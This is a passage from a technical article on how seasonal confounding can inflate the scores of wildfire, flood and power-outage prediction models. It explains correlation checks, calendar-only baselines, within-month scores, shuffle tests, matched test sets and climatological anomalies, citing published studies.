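Here $r_s$ and $r_c$ are the correlations of the label with the sine and cosine, and $r_{sc}$ is the correlation between the sine and cosine. $R$ is never negative, so it is usually slightly above zero by chance even when there is no seasonal pattern. In that case, with 200 independent days, $R^2$ averages about 0.01.

One sine and cosine pair can represent only one peak a year. Two peaks six months apart cancel out, so the check needs a second pair that completes two cycles a year, $\sin(4\pi d/D)$ and $\cos(4\pi d/D)$, where $d$ is the day of the year and $D$ the number of days in it. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of event days and event-free days, with the event-free days spread evenly over the year. If event frequency follows a smooth wave that peaks in April and October and drops to zero in between, $R$ is 0 for the first pair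 and 0.38 for the second.

A chi-square test on months compares the number of events in each month with the number expected if month made no difference, so it doesn't require choosing a wave. *Assessing the impact of external factors on the occurrence of emergencies* (2025) applies it to emergency calls in 11 Swiss areas and reports p-values below 0.05 for month in ten of them. The test needs enough events in each month, and it treats January and February as no more alike than January and July.

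### Neighbouring days are not independent

The t-test assumes that each day provides separate evidence. But a hot day usually follows another hot day, and a single storm can cause outages on several days running. The p-values are then too small. The usual correction replaces $n$ in the t-test with an effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}}\approx n\,\frac{1-\rho_x\rho_y}{1+\rho_x\rho_y}$$

Here $\rho_x$ is the correlation between one day's temperature and the next day's, and $\rho_y$ is the same for the event label. Suppose a record of 1,000 consecutive days has $\rho_x$ = 0.9 and $\rho_y$ = 0.5. The effective sample size is then about 380, and the correction raises the p-value of a correlation of 0.08 from about 0.01 to 0.12. If events never clustered, $\rho_y$ would be near zero and the correction would hardly matter, no matter how persistent the temperature was.

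The formula assumes that each day's influence fades steadily over the following days. Raw temperatures break this assumption because they follow a yearly cycle, so the correction works better on anomalies. The correction also does not apply directly to training sets whose event-free days come from scattered dates. A developer can instead resample whole years or whole storms and see how much r varies.

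The problem is worse when each storm supplies many examples. *Census Tract-Level Power Outage Prediction and Sensitivity Analysis During Extreme Events* (2026) classifies about 1,160 examples from only four events. It identifies temperature and social vulnerability as the main drivers of outages. It also finds that stronger gusts are associated with lower odds of an outage (odds ratio 0.70), but limits this result to its four-event sample. If temperature varied mainly between storms and hardly between places, the effective sample size would be close to four, and a correlation would have to exceed 0.95 to be significant at the 5% level.

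### Testing many variables

A developer who checks dozens of variables will find some correlations by chance. Schutte, Olivetti and colleagues, in *The Stippled Gridpoints are Statistically Significant*, calculate that 100 independent tests at the 5% level have a 99.41% chance of at least one false positive. In a sample of fifty weather and climate articles, they found 18 that marked statistical significance on a map, and only one of those had corrected for multiple testing.

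The most common correction in the geosciences limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among all positive results. It ranks the $N$ p-values from smallest to largest and looks for the largest one that satisfies

$$p_i\le\frac{i}{N}\,\alpha$$

where $i$ is the rank and $\alpha$ the acceptable rate, often 5% or 10%. That result and all those with smaller p-values count as significant. *Influence of global climate modes on wildfire occurrence* uses this correction, at a strict 1%, when relating simulated wildfires in the United States to climate patterns such as El Niño.

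*On-Line Monitoring of Escherichia coli in Raw Water* (Tryland, Eregno and colleagues, 2015) shows how much the correction can matter. The researchers analysed 649 daily tests of water from Oslo's main reservoir lake. They found *E. coli* in 57% of samples during the autumn, when the lake's layers mix, and in 4% when ice covered the lake. They then calculated point-biserial correlations between detection and seven weather measures in each of four seasons. Eight of the 28 correlations had p-values below 0.05, while chance alone would produce one or two.

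Two of the eight correlations remain significant at a false discovery rate of 5%. Both are under winter ice, one with the duration of rain (r = 0.29) and the other with the amount over 24 hours (r = 0.23). The paper nevertheless reports no significant correlation with the amount of rain. Its winter figures rest on only eight positive samples, three of them from December 2012, soon after the lake froze. Rain might therefore partly be a proxy for early winter.

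The same could apply to temperature during the autumn mixing, where r was −0.26. This period ran from late October into January in one of the two years, so colder days tended to come later. A correlation within a long season can still reflect the date. Tryland and colleagues give no correlations for the whole year, so their results do not show how much the season contributed.

The false discovery rate has a drawback for seasonal data. Schutte and colleagues point out that many strong results make the threshold more lenient for the rest. Their threshold was about 0.9% for most of the Northern Hemisphere but roughly ten times as high for northern Europe alone, where nearly every location had a strong signal. The same could happen with a list of model inputs. If 12 of 20 variables follow the season and have tiny p-values, the next variable passes with a p-value as high as 6.5% when $\alpha$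 is 10%, which is more lenient than an uncorrected test at 5%. Developers can avoid this by testing within seasons or on anomalies, where variables no longer pass just because they follow the calendar.

### Choosing inputs by correlation

Developers can also inflate a model's test score if they use correlations over the whole record to choose its inputs. Deman, Koppa and colleagues (2022), in *Seasonal prediction of Horn of Africa long rains using machine learning*, measured this effect for forecasts of March to May rainfall made one to three months ahead. They had 34 years of data. They searched maps of sea temperature and wind, and indices of ocean and atmospheric patterns, for predictors that correlated significantly with rainfall. They combined these with measurements from the regions that supply the rain's moisture.

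They tested four kinds of model in two ways. In one, they chose the correlated predictors using all 34 years, including the test years. In the other, they chose the predictors again for each test, leaving out that test's years.

With the first method, the models often beat ECMWF's seasonal forecasts, and the best model's predictions frequently had a correlation above 0.4 with actual rainfall. With the second, the correlation rarely exceeded 0.2 and was sometimes negative, and all four kinds of model did worse than ECMWF overall.

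With 34 years of data, a predictor needs a correlation of at least 0.34, positive or negative, to be significant at the 5% level. Among thousands of points on a map, many will reach that by chance. If the test years are included when selecting predictors, these chance correlations carry over into the test and look like skill. Deman and colleagues also found that changing the period slightly moved the correlated areas of ocean, as one would expect if the correlations were coincidences.

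Their study predicts amounts of rain, not disasters, but the same problem arises with a yes/no label. A developer who uses the point-biserial correlation to choose variables should calculate it only on the training years. This prevents an inflated score but does not remove a seasonal proxy, because the proxy's correlation will be just as strong in the test years.

### What published disaster models report

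No published paper on a disaster model seems to report all three correlations. The paper on HaorFloodAlert, the Bangladeshi flood-warning system, comes closest. It reports correlations between temperature and floods before and after subtracting monthly averages.

Developers also use correlation to find redundant inputs. *FL-MHSM* (2026), which maps flood and landslide risk in Kerala and Nepal, checks for pairs of inputs with a correlation above 0.8 and finds none. This screening removes duplicates but can leave a proxy in place. In the invented dataset, temperature and the half of the year have a correlation of 0.88, so a developer might drop the date and keep temperature, which carries nearly the same information.

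*Assessing wildfire susceptibility in Iran* (2025) also computes correlations only among its inputs, and notes that these do not assess the inputs' link to fires. It measures that link with normalised mutual information, which can detect curved relationships. This would help with events that peak in spring and autumn, but a score computed over the whole year still mixes a variable's effect with the season's.

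Some papers do report how inputs correlate with events. *Statistical and Machine Learning Models for Predicting Fire and Other Emergency Events* (2024) reports strong links between emergency events and household income, population and types of housing. These features do not change with the seasons, so they cannot act as seasonal proxies. In the Swiss study of emergencies, sunshine was the only weather variable with a notable correlation. The study notes that sunshine occurs only in the daytime, and the hour was among the variables most strongly correlated with emergencies. Sunshine may therefore be a proxy for the time of day, much as temperature can be for the time of year. Correlating sunshine with emergencies within each hour would test this.

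*Evaluating Large Language Models for Forced Outage Risk Prediction* (2026) uses correlation as one of two arguments that severe weather causes power outages. Weather had a correlation of 0.34 with outages an hour later, while outages had a correlation of at most 0.25 with later weather. Severe weather surely does cause outages, but this argument for it is weak. Outages cannot cause storms, so the 0.25 must come from something else, such as storms that last for hours or a stormy season, and the same things probably account for much of the 0.34.

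### What the correlations cannot show

None of the three correlations can show that a model uses temperature. The invented model whose scores have a correlation of 0.68 with temperature receives only wind and the date. Its scores follow temperature because both follow the season. A model that used the dryness of vegetation could have a similar correlation for a good reason, if warm weather dried the plants. To find out what a model uses, a developer has to change its inputs and see how its predictions respond.

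Temperature can still be a cause even if its correlation with disasters within seasons is near zero. Temperature may vary too little within a month, or there may be too few events, to detect its effect. Two effects can also cancel out, for example if heat raises the risk of fire but the hottest days tend to have little wind, which lowers it.

Slow effects are especially easy to miss. A hot summer can dry out vegetation over many weeks, so that by August a fire starts as easily on a cool day as on a hot one. Daily temperature would then have no correlation with fires within August, even though the heat of the preceding weeks had made them possible. Comparing August days with one another also removes most of the effect of the earlier heat, because they all follow nearly the same hot weeks. Comparing hot and cool summers could reveal it, but each year of the record would then provide only one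 observation.

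## Tests on the trained model

Tests on the trained model give better evidence of shortcuts than correlations do. Some compare the model's score with the score achievable from the season alone, and others change the model's inputs and measure how its predictions respond.

### The calendar-only baseline

A calendar-only baseline uses only the date as input. The simplest version predicts the probability of an event as the share of that month's training examples that were events. The developer fits it on the same training data as the full model and scores both on the same test set.

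If the full model does no better than the baseline, its score is no evidence that it learned anything beyond the season. If it does clearly better, it has learned something else too, but it may still rely heavily on the season. An improvement may appear in one measure and not in another. In the invented dataset, the half of the year alone gives 80% accuracy, and so does the best possible model with both season and wind, but the AUC rises from 0.80 to 0.86.

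Few papers on disaster models report such a baseline. Zhao, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *AI4Fire*, report one for 386 examples from Mesogeos, the Mediterranean wildfire dataset. They mainly wanted to know how well large language models predict fire danger from a written list of weather and land measurements.

| Predictor | AUPRC |
|---|---|
| Random guessing (the share of fires) | 0.339 |
| Calendar month only | 0.555 |
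| Simple temperature rule | 0.654 |
| Six language models | 0.485–0.697 |
| Classifier trained on the same measurements | 0.851 |

The trained classifier passes easily, but the month alone gives about two fifths of its improvement over random guessing. Neural networks trained on Mesogeos have scored about the same as this classifier, so the time of year could probably also account for much of their published performance. Of the six language models, only two beat the temperature rule, and the weakest was worse at ranking the examples than the month alone.

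Zhao and colleagues also gave each language model the monthly climatology for 2006–2019. Only one of the six improved by more than sampling error could explain, and the four proprietary models did slightly worse. Perhaps the models could already infer what was normal for the season. The comparison does not measure how much they relied on the month, because that would require removing or changing the month.

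A baseline can also have an unfair advantage. The calendar baseline was trained on data in which a third of the examples were fires, while the language models' prompts did not include that share. The baseline had a Brier score of 0.182, and the language models scored 0.193 to 0.322. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for an event, 0 for none), so lower is better. After Zhao and colleagues adjusted all the probabilities to the true share, the proprietary models scored 0.161 to 0.190 and the baseline 0.183. The adjustment leaves the AUPRC unchanged because it does not alter the ranking.

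### Why pooled scores reward knowing the climatology

Weather forecasters met the same problem long before developers of disaster models did. In *Measuring forecast skill*, Hamill and Juras (2006) imagined a planet with two small islands where nobody can forecast the weather, so the best anyone can do is quote each island's long-run averages. Daily temperatures follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 on both islands, but the mean is $+\alpha$ on one and $-\alpha$ on the other. The event to predict is a temperature above zero.

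Hamill and Juras simulated 40,000 days for each of two islands, with forecasts drawn at random from that island's climatology. These forecasts have no skill on either island. But when Hamill and Juras pooled the islands, three standard measures showed positive skill, and the apparent skill grew with the difference between the islands' climates. Most events happen on the warm island, where the forecasts also give high probabilities, so the forecasts score well on the pooled data just by distinguishing the islands.

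When $\alpha$ is 0.84, the chance of an event is 80% on one island and 20% on the other, as in the two halves of the invented year. The pooled AUC is then 0.80, although the AUC on each island is 0.5.

A skill score can correct this if it uses the right reference. *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* defines it as the gain in accuracy as a proportion of the total possible gain. For the Brier score (BS), this is

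$$\text{BSS}=1-\frac{\text{BS}_{\text{model}}}{\text{BS}_{\text{reference}}}$$

A perfect forecast gets 1, and a forecast no better than the reference gets 0. The usual reference is climatology, but analysts often calculate it as one average over all the data. On the two islands, that means a 50% chance every day, which is a poor forecast for both. Hamill and Juras propose calculating the skill separately for each group of samples with its own climatology, then averaging:

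$$\text{BSS}=\sum_k\frac{n_k}{n}\left(1-\frac{\text{BS}_{\text{model},k}}{\text{BS}_{\text{climatology},k}}\right)$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of samples in group $k$ and $n$ is the total. For disasters, each group could be one calendar month in one region. The climatology should come from the training years, since a forecaster would not have the test year's event rates.

The table applies these measures to four models of the invented dataset. Each model gives the correct probabilities for the inputs it receives.

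| Model's inputs | Accuracy | AUC, all days | AUC within halves, averaged | Skill against one yearly average | Skill against each half's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the year | 80% | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Temperature | 78% | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.05 |
| Half of the year and wind | 80% | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| Wind | 70% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.16 | −0.31 |

The date seems to give considerable skill when the baseline is a single yearly average, but that skill disappears, along with most of the combined model's, when the baseline is the average for each half of the year. Pooling the halves also understates the value of the wind. Adding wind to the date raises the AUC by only 0.06 over all days but by 0.20 within the halves. Hamill and Juras likewise point out that the more the climates of their islands differ, the harder it is to tell a good forecast from a mediocre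 one.

The wind model scores −0.31 even though it contains no seasonal shortcut. Its probabilities ignore how much more common events are in the warm half of the dataset, so they are worse than the seasonal averages. Skill against climatology measures whether a model improves on those averages, so it doesn't show whether the model relies on the season.

### Scores within each month

The within-season AUC avoids this difficulty because it compares only days from the same part of the year. The developer calculates the AUC separately for each month and averages the results, giving more weight to months with more data. If the average is near 0.5, the model cannot tell dangerous days from safe ones within a month, while an average clearly above 0.5 means that it can, even if it also uses the season as a shortcut.

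A model with a good within-month score can still be unsafe to use in the off-season. The combined model in the table has an AUC of 0.70 in both halves of the year, but at a 50% alarm threshold it misses every cold-half event. It uses wind to rank the cold-half days reasonably well, but because of the season it scores all of them below the threshold. Developers should therefore also report recall for each season at the threshold they plan to use.

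Small samples also make the monthly AUCs unreliable. A cold month in the invented dataset has about three events and thirteen event-free days, so a useless model's AUC for that month could easily fall anywhere from 0.13 to 0.87. Its average over all twelve months would usually fall between 0.40 and 0.60, so a score of 0.70 could be distinguished from chance but a score of 0.55 could not.

The AUPRC is unsuitable for comparing months because its baseline is the share of days with events, which changes with the season. In the invented example, a calendar-only model has an AUPRC of 0.80 in the warm half of the year and 0.20 in the cold half, though it cannot rank days within either half.

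*DailyWildfireCAN* (Ettahri, Abdelwahed and colleagues, 2026) includes a monthly breakdown of this kind. Its models predict which 90-metre cells around an existing Canadian fire will burn the next day. The table gives the AUPRC for two of them, a U-Net (a convolutional network for images) and a network that adds features from OlmoEarth, a general-purpose model of satellite images. The test fires come from 2024 and from regions the models had not seen in training.

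| Month | U-Net | OlmoEarth |
|---|---|---|
| March | 0.159 | 0.211 |
| April | 0.333 | 0.335 |
| June | 0.107 | 0.137 |
| July | 0.157 | 0.164 |
| August | 0.195 | 0.204 |
| September | 0.115 | 0.123 |

If there were a strong seasonal shortcut, we would expect the best results in high summer, but they peak in April. However, the whole test set has only 56 fires, so a few could determine a month's score. The share of cells that burn may also vary by month, which alone would change the AUPRC. Ettahri and colleagues suggest that the differences may reflect environmental conditions, fire behaviour and the mix of samples.

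The task also leaves little room for the usual shortcut, because every example already has a fire and the season cannot help a model decide whether one will start. The most important input is the map of what has already burned. When Ettahri and colleagues removed it, the U-Net's AUPRC for an unseen year in familiar regions fell from 0.285 to 0.014.

### Changing the date but keeping the weather

Scores show how much the season could contribute. To see how the model responds to an input, the developer can change that input. In a date swap, the developer takes a real test day, replaces its date with one from another season, keeps the weather the same and runs the model again. If the prediction hardly changes, the model does not depend much on the date itself.

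In the invented dataset, the model that uses season and wind gives a cold-half day with dry wind a 37% chance of an event. Changing only the date to the warm half raises the chance to 90%, which multiplies the odds by 16. Such a change isn't necessarily an error, but the developer has to compare its size with the real seasonal pattern. If events are rare, the invented record supports a factor of only about 4.

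A model with no date input passes this test whatever it has learned, so the developer has to keep the date and change the temperature instead. For a model trained on temperature and wind, warming that same day in the cold half of the year from 10 to 25 °C raises the prediction from about 37% to 90%, as if the date had changed.

This version runs into physical limits sooner. Suppose a July day has an air temperature of 28 °C and a dew point of 15 °C. If the developer replaces only the air temperature with a January value of 5 °C, the dew point is above the air temperature, which cannot happen in ordinary weather. Date swaps can also produce unrealistic inputs. The *CanadaFireSat* models receive the day of the year alongside each satellite image, so a developer could easily pair a July date with an image of snow-covered forest. The training data contain no such examples, so the model's output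 is weak evidence of how it will behave in use.

Smaller changes are more informative because they usually stay within conditions in the record. Examples are moving a date by three weeks, or warming a day by 3 °C and adjusting the humidity to match. Real days with unusual weather are better still, but the invented dataset has only about six.

### Shuffling temperature within a season

The developer can also shuffle the temperature values among the test days, run the trained model again and measure how far its score falls. An ordinary shuffle mixes values from the whole year, so it destroys both the seasonal information in temperature and the differences between days in the same month. Shuffling only among days of the same month destroys those day-to-day differences but keeps most of the seasonal information.

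The table gives the AUC of a model that ranks days by temperature, for the original invented dataset and for the altered version in which event days are 2 °C warmer than event-free days in the same half of the year. The within-season shuffle here exchanges values within each half.

| Dataset | No shuffle | Within-season shuffle | Whole-year shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
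| Event days 2 °C warmer | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

In the original, shuffling temperature within each season does not lower the model's performance, so the model fails the test because everything it gains from temperature comes from the season. In the altered version, the small drop from 0.84 to 0.80 comes from temperature differences within each half of the year. The larger this drop is relative to the drop from shuffling across the whole year, the stronger the evidence that the model uses temperature as more than a proxy for the season, though even a large drop would not show that heat causes events.

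If neither shuffle lowers the score, the model may not use temperature, or it may get the same information from other seasonal variables, such as solar radiation. Shuffling all these variables together, so that each day receives another day's complete set, addresses this problem and keeps the dew point from exceeding the air temperature.

The seasons used for the shuffle must be short. Shuffling temperatures across half a year also gives some May days July temperatures, and the resulting drop in performance would look like a response to daily weather. A month is usually safer, and two weeks is better if there are enough days. The developer should repeat the shuffle many times and average the results.

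### Testing the predictions for dependence on season

The neuroscientist Tamas Spisak proposed a more formal check, the partial confounder test, in 2022. Its null hypothesis is that the predictions have no link with the confounder beyond what the outcome explains:

$$\hat{y}\perp s\mid y$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the model's prediction, $s$ the season and $y$ the true outcome, and $\perp$ means "is independent of". Any good model predicts more events in seasons that have more of them, so the test compares predictions across seasons only among days with the same outcome.

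With a yes/no outcome and a few seasons, the procedure is simple:

1. Measure how strongly the predictions differ by season among event days, do the same among event-free days, and combine the two.
2. Shuffle the season labels among the event days, and separately among the event-free days. This keeps the link between season and outcome but breaks any further link with the predictions.
3. Repeat the shuffle a thousand times or more. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a link at least as strong as the real one.

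For continuous variables, Spisak's method uses shuffles that preserve the link between confounder and outcome. The developer does not have to retrain the model, whether or not the variables are continuous.

On event days in the invented dataset, the model with season and wind predicts an average chance of 82% in the warm half and 29% in the cold half. On event-free days, the averages are 71% and 18%. Random shuffles would almost never produce such gaps, so the model fails. The wind model passes because its averages, 58% on event days and 42% on event-free days, are the same in both halves.

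A failure proves dependence on season, but that dependence is not always a shortcut. Suppose winter fires needed dry wind more than summer fires did, so that it blew on 95% of event days in the cold half and 70% in the warm half. With unchanged weights, the wind model would average 68% on event days in the cold half and 58% in the warm half. With enough data, it would fail the test even though it has no access to the season. A pass can also mislead, because a record with only 20 winter events may be too small to reveal a moderate dependence. If one storm accounts for many examples, the developer has to shuffle whole storms.

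Spisak also defined a full confounder test, whose null hypothesis is that the predictions have no link with the outcome once the confounder is known. This hypothesis is exactly true for a model that uses only the calendar. With season as the confounder, the test is similar to checking whether the within-month AUC exceeds 0.5, but it also gives a p-value.

### The two CanadaFireSat test sets

A developer can also build a test set in which season doesn't distinguish events from event-free examples. Among published wildfire datasets, *CanadaFireSat* (journal version 2026) comes closest, although its harder test set also removes differences other than season.

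The models predict which 100-metre patches of a square 2.64 kilometres across will burn in the next eight days. The developers trained them on data from 2016–2021 and tuned them on data from 2022. Both test sets come from 2023, a record fire year.

In the ordinary test set, the event-free squares are spread evenly over the values of the Canadian fire-weather index, which combines temperature, humidity, wind and rain into a measure of fire danger. They can come from any date between the year's first and last fire. About four in ten have an index close to zero, which makes those squares easy to recognise as safe. For the harder set, the developers chose new event-free squares that match the fires on region, month, land cover and fire-weather index. The table gives the AUPRC in percent.

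| Model | Ordinary test set | Harder test set |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, images and weather | 57.0 | 27.1 |
| Transformer, images and weather | 56.3 | 25.1 |
| Convolutional network, images only | 53.3 | 26.3 |
| Convolutional network, weather and vegetation data only | 49.9 | 24.5 |
| Fire-weather index alone | 43.1 | 21.1 |

The AUPRC depends on the share of burned patches, so we need that share for each set before comparing the columns. It is 19.6% in the ordinary set. The paper does not give the share for the harder set, but we can estimate it from the counts it reports. If both sets contain the same fires, the share in the harder set must be between about 13% and 20%, and is probably near 17%.

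The difference in prevalence is too small to explain the drop. Alarms that are correct 57% of the time when 19.6% of patches burn would be correct roughly 53% of the time when 17% burn and 45% of the time when 13% burn, but the best model scored 27.1.

The same arithmetic matters more when comparing years. The best model's AUPRC rose from 46.1 in 2022 to 57.0 in 2023, but the share of burned patches also rose, from 11.5% to 19.6%. That increase alone could have lifted the score to about 62, so the higher score in 2023 is not evidence that the model got better at telling burned patches from unburned ones.

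The matching also removes most of the contrast in fire weather, which is a real driver of fires. Even a model with no shortcut would do worse on the harder set, so the drop from 57.0 to 27.1 can't be treated as the size of the seasonal shortcut. In the invented dataset, we can match the event-free days to the event days in two stages.

| Event-free days matched on | AUC, season and wind | AUC, wind only |
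|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| Half of the year | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Half of the year and wind | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Matching on season alone separates the two models, because only the one that relies on the season loses accuracy. Matching on wind as well brings both down to chance, so the size of the drop no longer shows which model had the shortcut. *CanadaFireSat* has no set matched on month only, so nobody can tell how much of its drop is due to each of season, land cover and fire weather.

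With matching, the fire-weather index's score falls from 43.1 to 21.1, not far above random guessing, as expected if the fires and event-free squares have nearly the same index values. The best network still scores 6 points higher, so it has learned something beyond the index and the month. The developers regard the score on this harder set as a lower bound on performance in an extreme year, with ignition as the main remaining difference between burned and unburned places. Adding data on population, roads and lightning raised the best score only from 27.1 to 27.8, but the networks had not trained on matched examples, so their training did little to make them use such data.

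### Splits by time

Holding out whole years is now common. CanadaFireSat does this, and Ettahri and colleagues also test new years and new regions separately. Their U-Net had an AUPRC of 0.285 in a new year, 0.218 in new regions and 0.175 when both were new. Such splits avoid the kind of leakage that inflated scores in the power-outage study, but they would not reveal a seasonal shortcut, because the held-out year has the same seasons.

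Holding out one calendar month at a time reveals more, because the season is nearly constant within the held-out month. The South Tyrol landslide model passed this test.

Holding out a whole season is a stricter test, but its results are easy to misread. Xu and colleagues trained their California fire model on June to August 2024 and tested it on October to keep later fires out of the training period. The October score could still help show the effect of season, but only when compared with the same model's score for a summer it had not trained on. Without that comparison, a low score could equally come from the small number of fires, the strict matching of cells or a generally weak model.

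A model trained only on summer days cannot learn that winter days are mostly free of fire, so it has little chance to learn the shortcut. Suppose we train a model on the warm half of the invented dataset and test it on the cold half. Temperature is unrelated to events within the warm half, so the model learns to use only the wind, and its AUC in the cold half is 0.70. But it also learns that 80% of days are event days, so it predicts an event on every cold-half day and is right on only 20% of them.

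The model still ranks well in the new season, but its probabilities are no longer accurate, so a developer needs to report both ranking and calibration. The good ranking doesn't show whether a model trained on the whole year relies on the season, since that model could have learned it. To test that model, the developer has to keep all seasons in the training data and evaluate it on unusual dates in later years or on a test set matched on month.

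### The order of the tests

It makes sense to start with the cheap tests and leave those that need new data or retraining until last.

1. Check the test set for leakage and count its events by month. Zhao and colleagues found a column in the Mesogeos files that separates fires from non-fires perfectly. The published models did not use it, but any model that did would make the later tests meaningless.
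2. Fit the calendar-only baseline and calculate skill against it. A model that does no better is not worth using in place of a calendar, whatever the reason.
3. Calculate the AUC within each month, and recall for each season at the intended threshold. A good AUC with poor winter recall suggests that the season is suppressing alarms.
4. Run the partial confounder test to see whether the predictions depend on season more than the outcomes explain.
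5. If they do, shuffle the temperature variables within and across months, then try small changes to the date and temperature. These tests help to identify which inputs carry the season into the predictions.
6. Build a test set matched on month alone, and add a second one matched on weather if there are enough examples. Retrain with months or seasons held out only if the earlier results leave the question open.

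All of these tests should cover the dates when people will use the model. For a service that runs only in July and August, the calendar baseline should use the week or the day, because the risk can still change between early July and late August.

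## Taking the season out of the data

If the tests show that a model depends too much on the season, the developer can change the data and retrain the model. Researchers call this deconfounding, which covers any change to the data or training meant to remove a confounder's influence on predictions. The developer can remove some of the information about the date from the features, or choose different event-free days so that the date is less predictive of the label. Every method has drawbacks, and some can reintroduce seasonal information in a form that is harder to notice.

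### Anomalies

One way to hide the date is to replace each temperature with its anomaly, the difference from the climatology for that place and date. In the invented dataset, a 20 °C day in the cold half of the year has an anomaly of +10 °C, while a 25 °C day in the warm half has an anomaly of zero. The calculation has four steps:

1. Set the test years aside and keep only the training years.
2. For each place, average the temperature on each calendar date over those years.
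3. Smooth the averages along the calendar.
4. Subtract them from every observation, in the training and test years alike.

*WeatherBench 2* (2023), a benchmark for AI weather models, averages the years 1990–2019 separately for each grid point, date and time of day. It then smooths these averages with a 61-day window whose weights fall steadily to zero at the edges. Without smoothing, 30 values per date are too few. If the temperature on a given date has a standard deviation of 4 °C, as in the invented dataset, a 30-year average has a standard error of 0.7 °C, so the averages would jump from one date to the next. Smoothing also flattens the yearly cycle a little. If the invented temperatures followed a smooth yearly wave, this window would make the midsummer average about 0.3 °C too low.

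The climatology has to exclude the test years because a real forecaster would not have data from them. *A comparison of stretched-grid and limited-area modelling for data-driven regional weather forecasting* (2025) leaves out 2020 for this reason. Risbey, Squire and colleagues (2021), in *Standard assessments of climate forecast skill can be misleading*, show that the choice of years can change a result. They compared climate models with a simple regression at forecasting El Niño. Several of the climate models did somewhat worse than the regression when the climatology came from earlier years, but the difference disappeared when it came from the test period. Short records sometimes force a compromise. *BG4Sea* (2026), which forecasts ocean conditions, has usable data only from 2010 onward, so it calculates monthly averages from its training and validation years together.

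The averages should also come from the full weather record, because the training examples include too many event days. In one version of the invented dataset, event days are 2 °C warmer than event-free days in the same half of the year. If events are rare in the full record, its averages lie close to those of the event-free days, while the training averages are higher by about 1.6 °C in the warm half and 0.4 °C in the cold half. Subtracting the training averages would shrink the 2 °C difference, which reflects a real effect of heat, to about 1.3 °C.

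In the original dataset, wind is the only useful input for a model that receives just anomalies and wind. Like the wind rule, this model is somewhat less accurate on data that resembles the record but catches most of the cold-half events.

### What anomalies lose and what they leave in

Subtracting the climatology removes the information needed to apply absolute thresholds, such as the freezing point of water at 0 °C. An anomaly of −12 °C means −2 °C on a day in the invented cold half and 13 °C on a day in the warm half, so a model that receives only the anomaly cannot reliably predict whether ice will form on power lines. The developer can add a separate feature for frost, but frost occurs only in the colder months, so the feature partly reveals the season again.

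Anomalies can also flag days that are unusual but harmless. *Recent Climatology (1991–2020) and Trends in Local Warm and Cold Season Extreme Temperature Days and Nights in Arabia* defines warm and cold events relative to the calendar date. Many of its winter "warm events" were mild days, which may even have brought relief.

Subtracting the mean for each date leaves some of the season in the data because temperatures vary more at some times of year than at others. Suppose the standard deviation were 3 °C in the warm half of the year and 6 °C in the cold half. An anomaly of more than 8 °C in either direction would then be about 24 times as likely in the cold half, and a flexible model could learn to treat large anomalies as a sign of winter. Dividing each anomaly by the standard deviation for its date corrects this. *Weather Emulators at the Frontier of Heat Extremes Predictability* (2026)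 calculates both the mean and the standard deviation for each place, date and time of day, and smooths them over 31 days.

Wide windows are safe for averages but not for extreme thresholds, such as a flag for days above the 90th percentile for their date. Brunner and Voigt (2024), in *Pitfalls in diagnosing temperature extremes*, pooled the 31 days around each date and found that the flag marked 9% of days worldwide instead of the intended 10%, a shortfall of 10%. The shortfall exceeded 30% in some regions and 75% in some months. The problem is worst where the normal temperature changes quickly with the date and actual temperatures vary little from day to day. The warmest days in the window then come mostly from one end, so the threshold is too high for the date in the middle. The flag therefore becomes rare in spring and autumn, which makes it a seasonal proxy itself. Subtracting the average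 seasonal cycle before calculating the threshold reduced the worldwide shortfall to 0.5%.

### A baseline in a warming climate

A fixed baseline goes out of date as the climate warms. *WeatherBench 2* acknowledges that its 30-year baseline includes some climate drift and does not correct for it. If a place warmed steadily by 0.03 °C a year, an ordinary day in 2026 would have an anomaly of about +0.6 °C relative to 1990–2019, and an ordinary day in 1990 would have one of about −0.4 °C. The anomaly would then carry information about the year, so if recent events were better recorded than old ones, a model could learn to associate positive anomalies with events even if heat had no effect on them.

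Warming that is uneven across the year also puts a seasonal signal back into the data. Kariyawasam and colleagues found that warming in Australia was strongest between late July and early October, so days in those weeks look unusually warm every year relative to an old baseline.

A sliding baseline, recalculated from the most recent years, stays closer to the present climate. In the study by Risbey and colleagues, the climate models did better with sliding or growing baselines than with a fixed one. But a sliding baseline can hide a real increase in danger. In the version of the invented dataset where heat causes events, 3 °C of warming multiplies the odds of an event by about 1.5. A model using anomalies from a fixed baseline would include this increase, while one using a fully updated baseline would miss it because the new heat would count as normal. A fixed baseline is therefore safer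 if heat is a driver, and a sliding one is safer if temperature is mostly a proxy. A developer who does not know which applies could use a sliding baseline and add the year's average temperature as a separate feature, since it barely reveals the month.

### Seasonal controls

Statisticians often leave the weather data unchanged and add a control, a variable that represents the season. *Controlling the Weather* (Simonsohn and Simmons, 2016) examined ten articles from economics, business, statistics and psychology that used weather to predict human behaviour. The articles typically controlled for the month and occasionally for the week. Simonsohn and Simmons argue that neither is enough, because the seasons change continuously while these controls change in steps.

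In Philadelphia, for example, the long-run average temperature rises from 39 °F on 1 March to 50 °F on 31 March. A month indicator assigns 44 °F to every day of the month, so the 11-degree rise stays in the data and can be mistaken for an effect of the weather. Weekly indicators leave a rise about a quarter as large within each week. Monthly anomalies like those in *BG4Sea* have the same weakness as month indicators, because they subtract one average from the whole month.

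Simonsohn and Simmons then tried to predict the length of the day in Bangkok from the temperature in Philadelphia on the same date. Neither can affect the other, so a proper control for season should remove any link between them. Temperature was still a significant predictor with either monthly or weekly indicators. The link disappeared once they included Philadelphia's historical average temperature for each date.

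A little algebra shows why. Write the day's temperature as $T=C+A$, where $C$ is the historical average for the date and $A$ is the anomaly. A regression that includes both $T$ and $C$ is then

$$y=a+bT+cC=a+bA+(b+c)C$$

The weight $b$ now measures only the link between the outcome $y$ and the anomaly. Bangkok's day length depends only on the date, and anomalies average zero on every date, so $b$ is near zero. Month indicators used in place of $C$ would not remove all of the seasonal rise in $T$ during March. Day length also rises during March, so $b$ can still pick up the season.

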